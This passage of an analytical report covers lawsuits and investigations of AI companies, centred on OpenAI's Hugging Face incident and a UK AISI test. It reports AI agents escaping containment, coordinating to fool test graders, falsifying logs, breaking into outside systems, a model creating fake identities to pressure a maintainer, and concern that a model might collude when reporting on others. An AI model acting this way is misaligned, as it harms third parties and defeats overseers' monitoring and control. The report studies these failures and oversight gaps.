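In its formal answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. The company said he had misused the product, since its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had tested how GPT-4o handled mental health before releasing the model.

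The argument about Adam's history is serious, because the family has to prove that the product contributed to his death. The argument based on the terms of use is much weaker because, like the warnings in Tesla's manual, such terms protect few people if the company can see that users ignore them.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court could handle their shared discovery and legal questions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He also put the cases on hold until they had a trial judge. By 1 December there were 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

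OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the courts agree, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. No jury appears to have decided any of the coordinated cases.

The number of suits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because several suits can repeat the same allegation without adding evidence for it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over safety claims and harm to users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight shared the same lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are identical.

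### What the Garcia settlement kept private

Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies had got closer to trial. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court that October.

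In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Google remained a defendant because Garcia had plausibly alleged that it contributed to the technology. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway made no finding that the app had harmed Sewell.

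Her ruling allowed discovery on the product's design to proceed, and the court set a trial for November 2026. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had not let her see her son's final messages, claiming they were confidential trade secrets. The Raines could read Adam's conversations before they hired a lawyer, but a parent without access to the account may depend on the company for this basic evidence.

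In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. The public therefore never learned what employees knew about teenage users, what tests they had run before release, or what Google knew about the risks. Two months earlier, Character Technologies had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Any internal debate behind that change is still private.

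### Meta's messages about AI companions

The most revealing internal records about chatbots and minors came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed against Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Discovery also covered the company's AI companions, chatbots that can play a friend or a romantic partner. A filing that quotes employees' emails and messages became public in January 2026, and Reuters reported on it.

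In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the rules on companions to be "less restrictive than proposed" and stressed choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

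Torrez argued that Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused Torrez of cherry-picking. Stone said even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, and that adults not be able to create under-18 chatbots for romance.

A February 2024 message in the records supports Stone's reply, since it attributes both positions to Zuckerberg. He seems to have sided with the safety staff on the danger that Sinha raised but overruled them on parental controls, though the evidence for the second point is an employee's report of what other managers said he had decided. Torrez's account is therefore too sweeping, but the messages establish that safety staff asked for a specific protection and did not get it. A deposition could clarify who made that decision and why.

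A leaked document had already suggested that the problem went beyond one meeting. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples erroneous and removed them. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so the review process failed as well as the drafting. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, days before Reuters reported on the court filing.

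### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The Raines can prove what ChatGPT told their son. To prove how often it gives such answers, plaintiffs would need many other users' conversations. A copyright case has tested how hard these are to obtain. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to measure how often it reproduced their articles.

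On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she observed that OpenAI had not said whether it had taken steps to preserve the data, or even whether it could. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying business customers' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

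OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and disregarded their choices about their data. The objection was reasonable, because people who had deleted conversations had no part in the dispute and could not have expected a court to order those conversations kept. The court ended the general requirement to save new logs that autumn, but the parties kept fighting over existing logs.

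The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In a brief that November, OpenAI (2025) argued that at most 0.006 percent of the conversations, or about 1,200, could support the publishers' claim. Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that OpenAI also compared the demand to making Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext.

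OpenAI's percentage is a good reason to protect the other conversations but a weak reason to withhold them, because nobody can calculate how often a chatbot does something from only the cases in which it did. A family trying to show how ChatGPT usually responds to suicidal users would face the same problem. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the sample with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, reasoning that users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI.

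OpenAI's first version of the data contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version a week before fact discovery ended. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, but put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

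### The sanctions motion of July 2026

On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and concealing its ability to search them. The motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026) relies heavily on Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf. Monaco had sworn in May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build one.

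Wang found that Monaco was insufficiently prepared for his first deposition and that objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, so she ordered a second. According to the publishers, he then admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI already had search tools from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text. They say OpenAI also had 78 million conversations from which it had removed personal details by June 2023, before anyone sued.

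If the publishers are right, OpenAI gave the court a seriously misleading account of what it could do. But the public version of the motion redacts most of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders must rely on his opponents' description of it. Part of the conflict may also have an innocent explanation, because searching 78 million prepared conversations is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage, and some of Monaco's earlier statements concerned the full archive. That explanation is less convincing for his claim that no mechanism existed for any large set of logs.

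In their allegation about deletion, the publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable but did not destroy them, and deleted billions of others, including temporary chats and conversations that users had chosen to delete. Their most damaging claim is that after the parties had agreed on the 20 million conversations, and while the preservation order was in force, OpenAI let more than a million of them disappear and substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

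The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI replied on 14 August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Microsoft also opposed the motion, warning of "significant spillover prejudice" to itself, according to Whitford's *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* (2026).

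The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by December 2026. Wang's criticisms of the redactions and the first deposition stand, but the claims of deliberate concealment and unlawful deletion are still allegations. The court can tell jurors to presume that lost logs would have hurt OpenAI only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the publishers of them. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case eventually recovered the crash data Tesla had failed to produce, but OpenAI has said it cannot restore the conversations it deleted.

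## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had fought in court over access to ChatGPT's logs, but it invited outside researchers to investigate this incident while its own inquiry was still under way. Because OpenAI had invited them, it could decide what they would examine.

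OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. The company promised a review with external advisers, which its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, and the outside researchers published their findings the same day.

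### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone. During training in May, some of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software, and this grew into an improvised message board. The sequence of events below comes from OpenAI's technical report and from its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
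|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have | OpenAI does not explain how the team responded |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed under heavy use by agents, and responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | They opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
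| 11 to 13 July | Apparently nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 to 20 July | Another alarm led staff to the agents' activity | They began stopping the tests, connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |

At the time of the 27 June alarm, responders already knew that agents were using the server as a message board, but the test went on. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the server's failure did not know about the board or what the messages meant. The information had not reached the people in the company who needed it. Similarly, at Cruise, a paralegal drafted the federal crash report without knowing about the dragging, which colleagues had discussed for hours.

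The on-call staff may have acted reasonably. They were watching a test of how well models could hack, so some probing of OpenAI's own network may not have looked alarming. But OpenAI did not publish the staff's reasoning or say whom they told or whether anyone objected, so it is hard to know whether they were careless, short of information or reluctant to interrupt the work.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August, based on what OpenAI had disclosed by then, that staff "didn't notice for weeks". That is true of the first two weeks after the agents' first message on 12 May. The technical report is more damaging because it shows that, for most of the time before the break-in, somebody at OpenAI had already noticed.

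OpenAI also conceded more in its summary than in its technical report. In the report it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". It also acknowledged in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble had contributed to the incident. The admission is clear but general, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

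A court might find it hard to learn more. Outside lawyers were closely involved in OpenAI's response, and the company brought in experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. OpenAI could claim privilege over analysis that CrowdStrike wrote for the lawyers.

### Why the safeguards were missing

OpenAI deliberately switched off some safeguards. Its public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and a model that runs into those filters during a test will look less capable than it is. OpenAI wants to know the most a model could do before deciding how to protect the public version. This is a good reason to disable the filters, but doing so makes the isolation around the test far more important.

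The purpose of the tests does not explain the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed what the tests measured. OpenAI already had software that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. The software covered many of the company's major training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but it did not run on these tests. OpenAI says it had concentrated on coding agents rather than research work, but that does not justify the gap.

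OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this check itself, already knowing the outcome, as Uber did when it replayed the Tempe crash through newer software. For its review, OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A page helps only if the person who receives it acts, which did not happen on 27 June.

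In June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

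The company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A pause is better evidence of a company's priorities than a new protocol, because it delays products and costs money.

Outsiders will have trouble checking the rest. Under the heading "Changes made", the technical report lists several things OpenAI was still developing, including a tool to halt tests across the company. OpenAI's internal safety advisers and its board committee reviewed the plans, but nobody outside the company had the job of checking later what it had finished. The NTSB did this kind of follow-up on Uber's reforms.

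Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought the technical report included some good practical steps but showed little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that talk of machines going rogue helps OpenAI avoid responsibility for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident.

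Khlaaf's point about responsibility is strong, since people chose to restart the tests on 7 July and to run them without monitoring. Her claim about prevention is less certain, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws, and ordinary precautions might not have protected against all of them. But OpenAI now says that tests should not rely on any single barrier to contain them, which is a long-standing principle of security engineering.

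### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

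METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and METR made some of them. METR wrote that, apart from the cases it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One cut METR acknowledged concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

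That model, an internal one not intended for release, accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers could read its transcripts but could not run it, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the researchers from repeating the test under different conditions to find out what had caused the behaviour.

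OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and 13 July because the attack on Hugging Face had effectively ended by then. The period leaves out the observation in late May and the days after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

The choice of questions probably limited the investigation more than the choice of dates did. The alarm of 27 June and the server failure of 4 July both fell within the period covered, but METR did not assess how OpenAI handled them. It had agreed to answer seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the accuracy of its technical report.

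At OpenAI's request, one of the seven questions was whether ExploitGym, the hacking test, had contributed to the behaviour. METR found that it had. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this finding. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The finding helps OpenAI by putting some of the blame on the test, but OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how long the agents could keep trying.

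METR also agreed not to investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

METR studied in great detail what the machines did, but its report contains almost nothing about what people at OpenAI decided, or why. The report is therefore good evidence of how badly a test can go wrong, but only indirect evidence of OpenAI's safety culture. Quinn Emanuel's assignment at Cruise was almost the reverse, since it covered what employees knew and not the safety of the cars.

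### How a larger set of transcripts changed the findings

On their first visit, the researchers received about 80 transcripts and, at their request, about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a sensible way to retrace a break-in but a poor way to find out why it happened, because it tends to miss agents that worked on related projects or helped to organise them.

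On 3 August METR asked for broader data but said it could continue without them if it described the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial time. During the second visit, the researchers tested how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three.

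OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. This time the transcripts came from a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board during the test. METR estimated that the agents in the final collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

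After the second visit, the researchers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the larger set, they could trace who had written and read each message. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, and that hundreds had worked on shared projects to fool the software that scored the test. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined, grew out of one of these projects. The researchers also realized they had mistaken a leading agent's name for a phase of a project. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

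If METR had published after the first visit, its account would have been thinner and partly mistaken. OpenAI deserves credit for helping to establish that the first set of material was inadequate and for replacing it. But METR could only ask for the rest, so a company with more to hide could have refused to go beyond the original two days.

The fuller data also led METR to disagree with OpenAI's technical report, which explained the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 percent seemed to be after the scoring system and about 30 percent after solutions or other agents' records. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and METR did not check the results carefully. OpenAI's summary is closer to METR's view than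 the technical report is.

The other, more important disagreement is about whether agents succeeded in falsifying the logs. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record, so that it showed a different command or result from the real one. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI gave METR a different record from the one its monitors read, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

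The falsifications matter because monitoring, one of OpenAI's main remedies, depends on accurate records. METR added, however, that they were small, obvious experiments, and that it had found no case in which an agent erased the record of something it had already done.

### Relying on a model that had taken part

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The three investigators could have read only a small fraction of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

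The model made some ordinary errors. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which the researchers did not notice for some time, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the plan.

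METR also considered the worse possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol might cooperate with other agents when asked to report on them, since it had already cooperated with them in activity that it recognised as out of bounds. The researchers did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught it.

This affects some findings much more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from a fairly simple count, and the researchers read many of the messages themselves. But METR's finding that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, as opposed to automatic checks, depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol having searched the transcripts properly. That finding is also reassuring for OpenAI, so it needs a second look more than any other, with a different model or many more human readers.

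METR argues that without this approach there would have been no comparable investigation in the time available. That seems right, and the researchers took sensible precautions, such as checking their reconstructed timeline against exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. Using another developer's model would have avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would probably have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems.

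### The argument over voluntary access

Jackson and Ford, who write for the publication Transformer, praised OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers but objected that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits on the investigation, but thought OpenAI should not have set those limits itself.

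The New York Times made a similar criticism in an article about watchdogs "kept on a short leash". In a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduced, Khlaaf pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. OpenAI had cited intellectual property when it limited METR to 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in METR's private report. Khlaaf's comparison shows that companies can allow inspections and still protect their secrets, though inspectors in those industries usually have legal authority, as the NTSB does.

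The investigators saw the exercise more favourably. METR wrote that it "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI had let them in early, answered their questions, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice. If OpenAI got a lot of bad publicity for cooperating, the next company might decide to investigate alone.

In a footnote, METR's researchers admitted they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this concern had affected "judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They said they stood by their substantive conclusions.

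METR was honest to say so, and the report does not read like a favour to OpenAI, since it contains plenty that embarrasses the company. The pressure probably affected tone and emphasis more than facts. But readers cannot tell which passages METR softened, and any investigator who needs a company's goodwill to get access to the next incident will face the same pressure. Cotra herself wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

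Anthropic's arrangement suggests that OpenAI could have offered more. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation that can be extended. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. Those terms would have let METR look for a wider pattern at OpenAI too. However, they are only what Anthropic promised at the start, and the published result will be a better test of the arrangement.

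In September Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

### The UK institute's inquiry into its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had its own incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts between 25 and 28 July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the 19 actions came from ten of the attempts. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted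 Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attacks failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

AISI had given the models access to the internet and turned off their hacking safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI also hadn't told them to stay off the internet. AISI was therefore investigating its own decisions, with no outsider to check its account. But iTnews reported that it published those decisions within about a week of the test and reviewed about 40,000 earlier transcripts. The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI did not allow it to assess the company's safeguards or search for earlier incidents.

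Unlike METR, AISI could run the scenario again. At first it did not know whether the model had understood that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that telling the model it was attacking a real, uninvolved person did not make attacks less frequent. When AISI asked about such an attack separately, the model often answered that it would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real use.

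Anthropic had reasons to blame the test rather than the model, and AISI had the opposite incentive. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the model had deliberately been given internet access. In October, the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* was much more critical of the model, describing its conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement deserves some weight because it went against Anthropic's interest, and because AISI had examined the incident separately and could have contradicted a more flattering one.

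## Government demands for information from frontier labs

METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. State attorneys general, however, can issue subpoenas, European regulators can demand documents from companies that sell AI models in the EU, and private plaintiffs can use discovery if their case survives long enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told his office it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

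### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early September. He had cleared OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, after the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. Bonta can therefore ask whether the committee reviewed the model that did most of the hacking, a model OpenAI never meant to release.

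Other states had acted sooner. In August, 15 of them sent OpenAI a joint letter demanding an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include its employees, officers and board members, so the company cannot answer from its security team's files alone. Several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, and the company promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026). None of these states appears to have published what it received.

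Bonta served his subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into "incidents" involving OpenAI and its models, a broader scope than METR's assignment, which excluded any search for a wider pattern. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted that reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and other developers had appeared the day before.

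In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had responded to the state with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described some of the incidents in general terms. He also alleged that OpenAI had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

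Bonta's description of what OpenAI handed over is probably accurate, since his lawyers have the documents and OpenAI could easily expose a false account. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. He sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and large companies often take months to hand over documents while their lawyers negotiate over scope. California law also let him ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, which would have produced a ruling on whether his demands were reasonable, but no judge appears to have issued one.

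### What California alleges

The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, then ran dangerous tests without either. He blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of failing to monitor continuously, as it promised in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on severe risks.

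Some of this repeats what OpenAI has already conceded, and some of it rests on nothing public so far:

| Claim in the complaint | What supported it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI and METR both described the break-in in detail |
| OpenAI removed safeguards for testing | OpenAI said so, and gave its reasons |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs | OpenAI conceded that early signals should have led to an earlier response, but not that anyone ignored them |
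| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's account of what OpenAI told it |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
| OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety | Allegation |
| OpenAI thwarted the investigation | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes |

The complaint is imprecise in at least one place. Bonta wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's timeline, an alarm led its staff to the agents after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. OpenAI was still days late, but its own monitoring helped it discover the problem.

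According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, and that the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI lost weeks when it suspended some training in August. A six-day pause is much weaker evidence of a change in priorities, unless the company had specific repairs to make and finished them.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

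The most informative allegation is Bonta's claim that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

This claim has better support than most allegations in a complaint. Bonta made all his factual claims on "information and belief", as the Raines did about OpenAI's internal conduct, but OpenAI itself gave his office the information for this one. The company did not dispute the number in the statement it issued that day. It is less clear whether OpenAI would accept the phrase "lost control", which may be the state's term for events the company described more mildly. Only the original letter or testimony would settle that.

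The number of incidents means little unless "incident" is defined. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face as roughly 17,600 separate actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI could reasonably count all of them as one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute counted individual actions in its own test and found 19 in ten attempts. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers what sounds like an even broader category, since a model can behave in a concerning way without escaping anyone's control. A list of 80 incidents could contain 80 break-ins, or a few break-ins and many cases of an agent opening a web page it should not have reached.

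OpenAI has also not published the total number of test runs that produced the 80 incidents. The UK institute did publish its total, so outsiders can work out that about 8 percent of its 122 attempts went wrong. OpenAI's rate would be the same if its 80 incidents came from 1,000 runs, but only one in 125,000 if they came from ten million. Even an accurate rate would be hard to compare with another lab's, because agents escape more often when a test rewards hacking and the safeguards are off. The rate also matters less to victims than to engineers, since knowing that millions of other runs were uneventful doesn't help a company whose server an agent has broken into.

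A high count of reported incidents can also reflect diligence. Tesla reports more crashes than its competitors partly because its cars send it crash data, and a lab that searches its old transcripts carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Regulators who treat a high count alone as proof of carelessness would give every lab a reason to stop searching.

The gap between the two figures is more troubling than either figure. If both use the same definition, OpenAI left at least 53 incidents out of its public disclosures. It may have been investigating some of them, combined several into one announcement or told the affected organisations privately. Or it may have published the ones that outsiders were likely to discover anyway. A dated list showing what each agent reached, when staff noticed and whom they told would make it much easier to decide between these explanations. This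 is roughly the information that Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide.

### OpenAI's reply and the state's case

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) both quote his statement. He listed the technical report, the independent investigation, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

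Pusateri is right that the problem is not OpenAI's alone. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own, and that METR told Congress many frontier labs rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This helps OpenAI against the charge that it was unusually careless, but not against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own safeguards.

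His point about cooperation is weaker, because everything he listed was voluntary and OpenAI controlled the scope of each item. Bonta's complaint is about what happened when someone asked for records OpenAI had not chosen to release.

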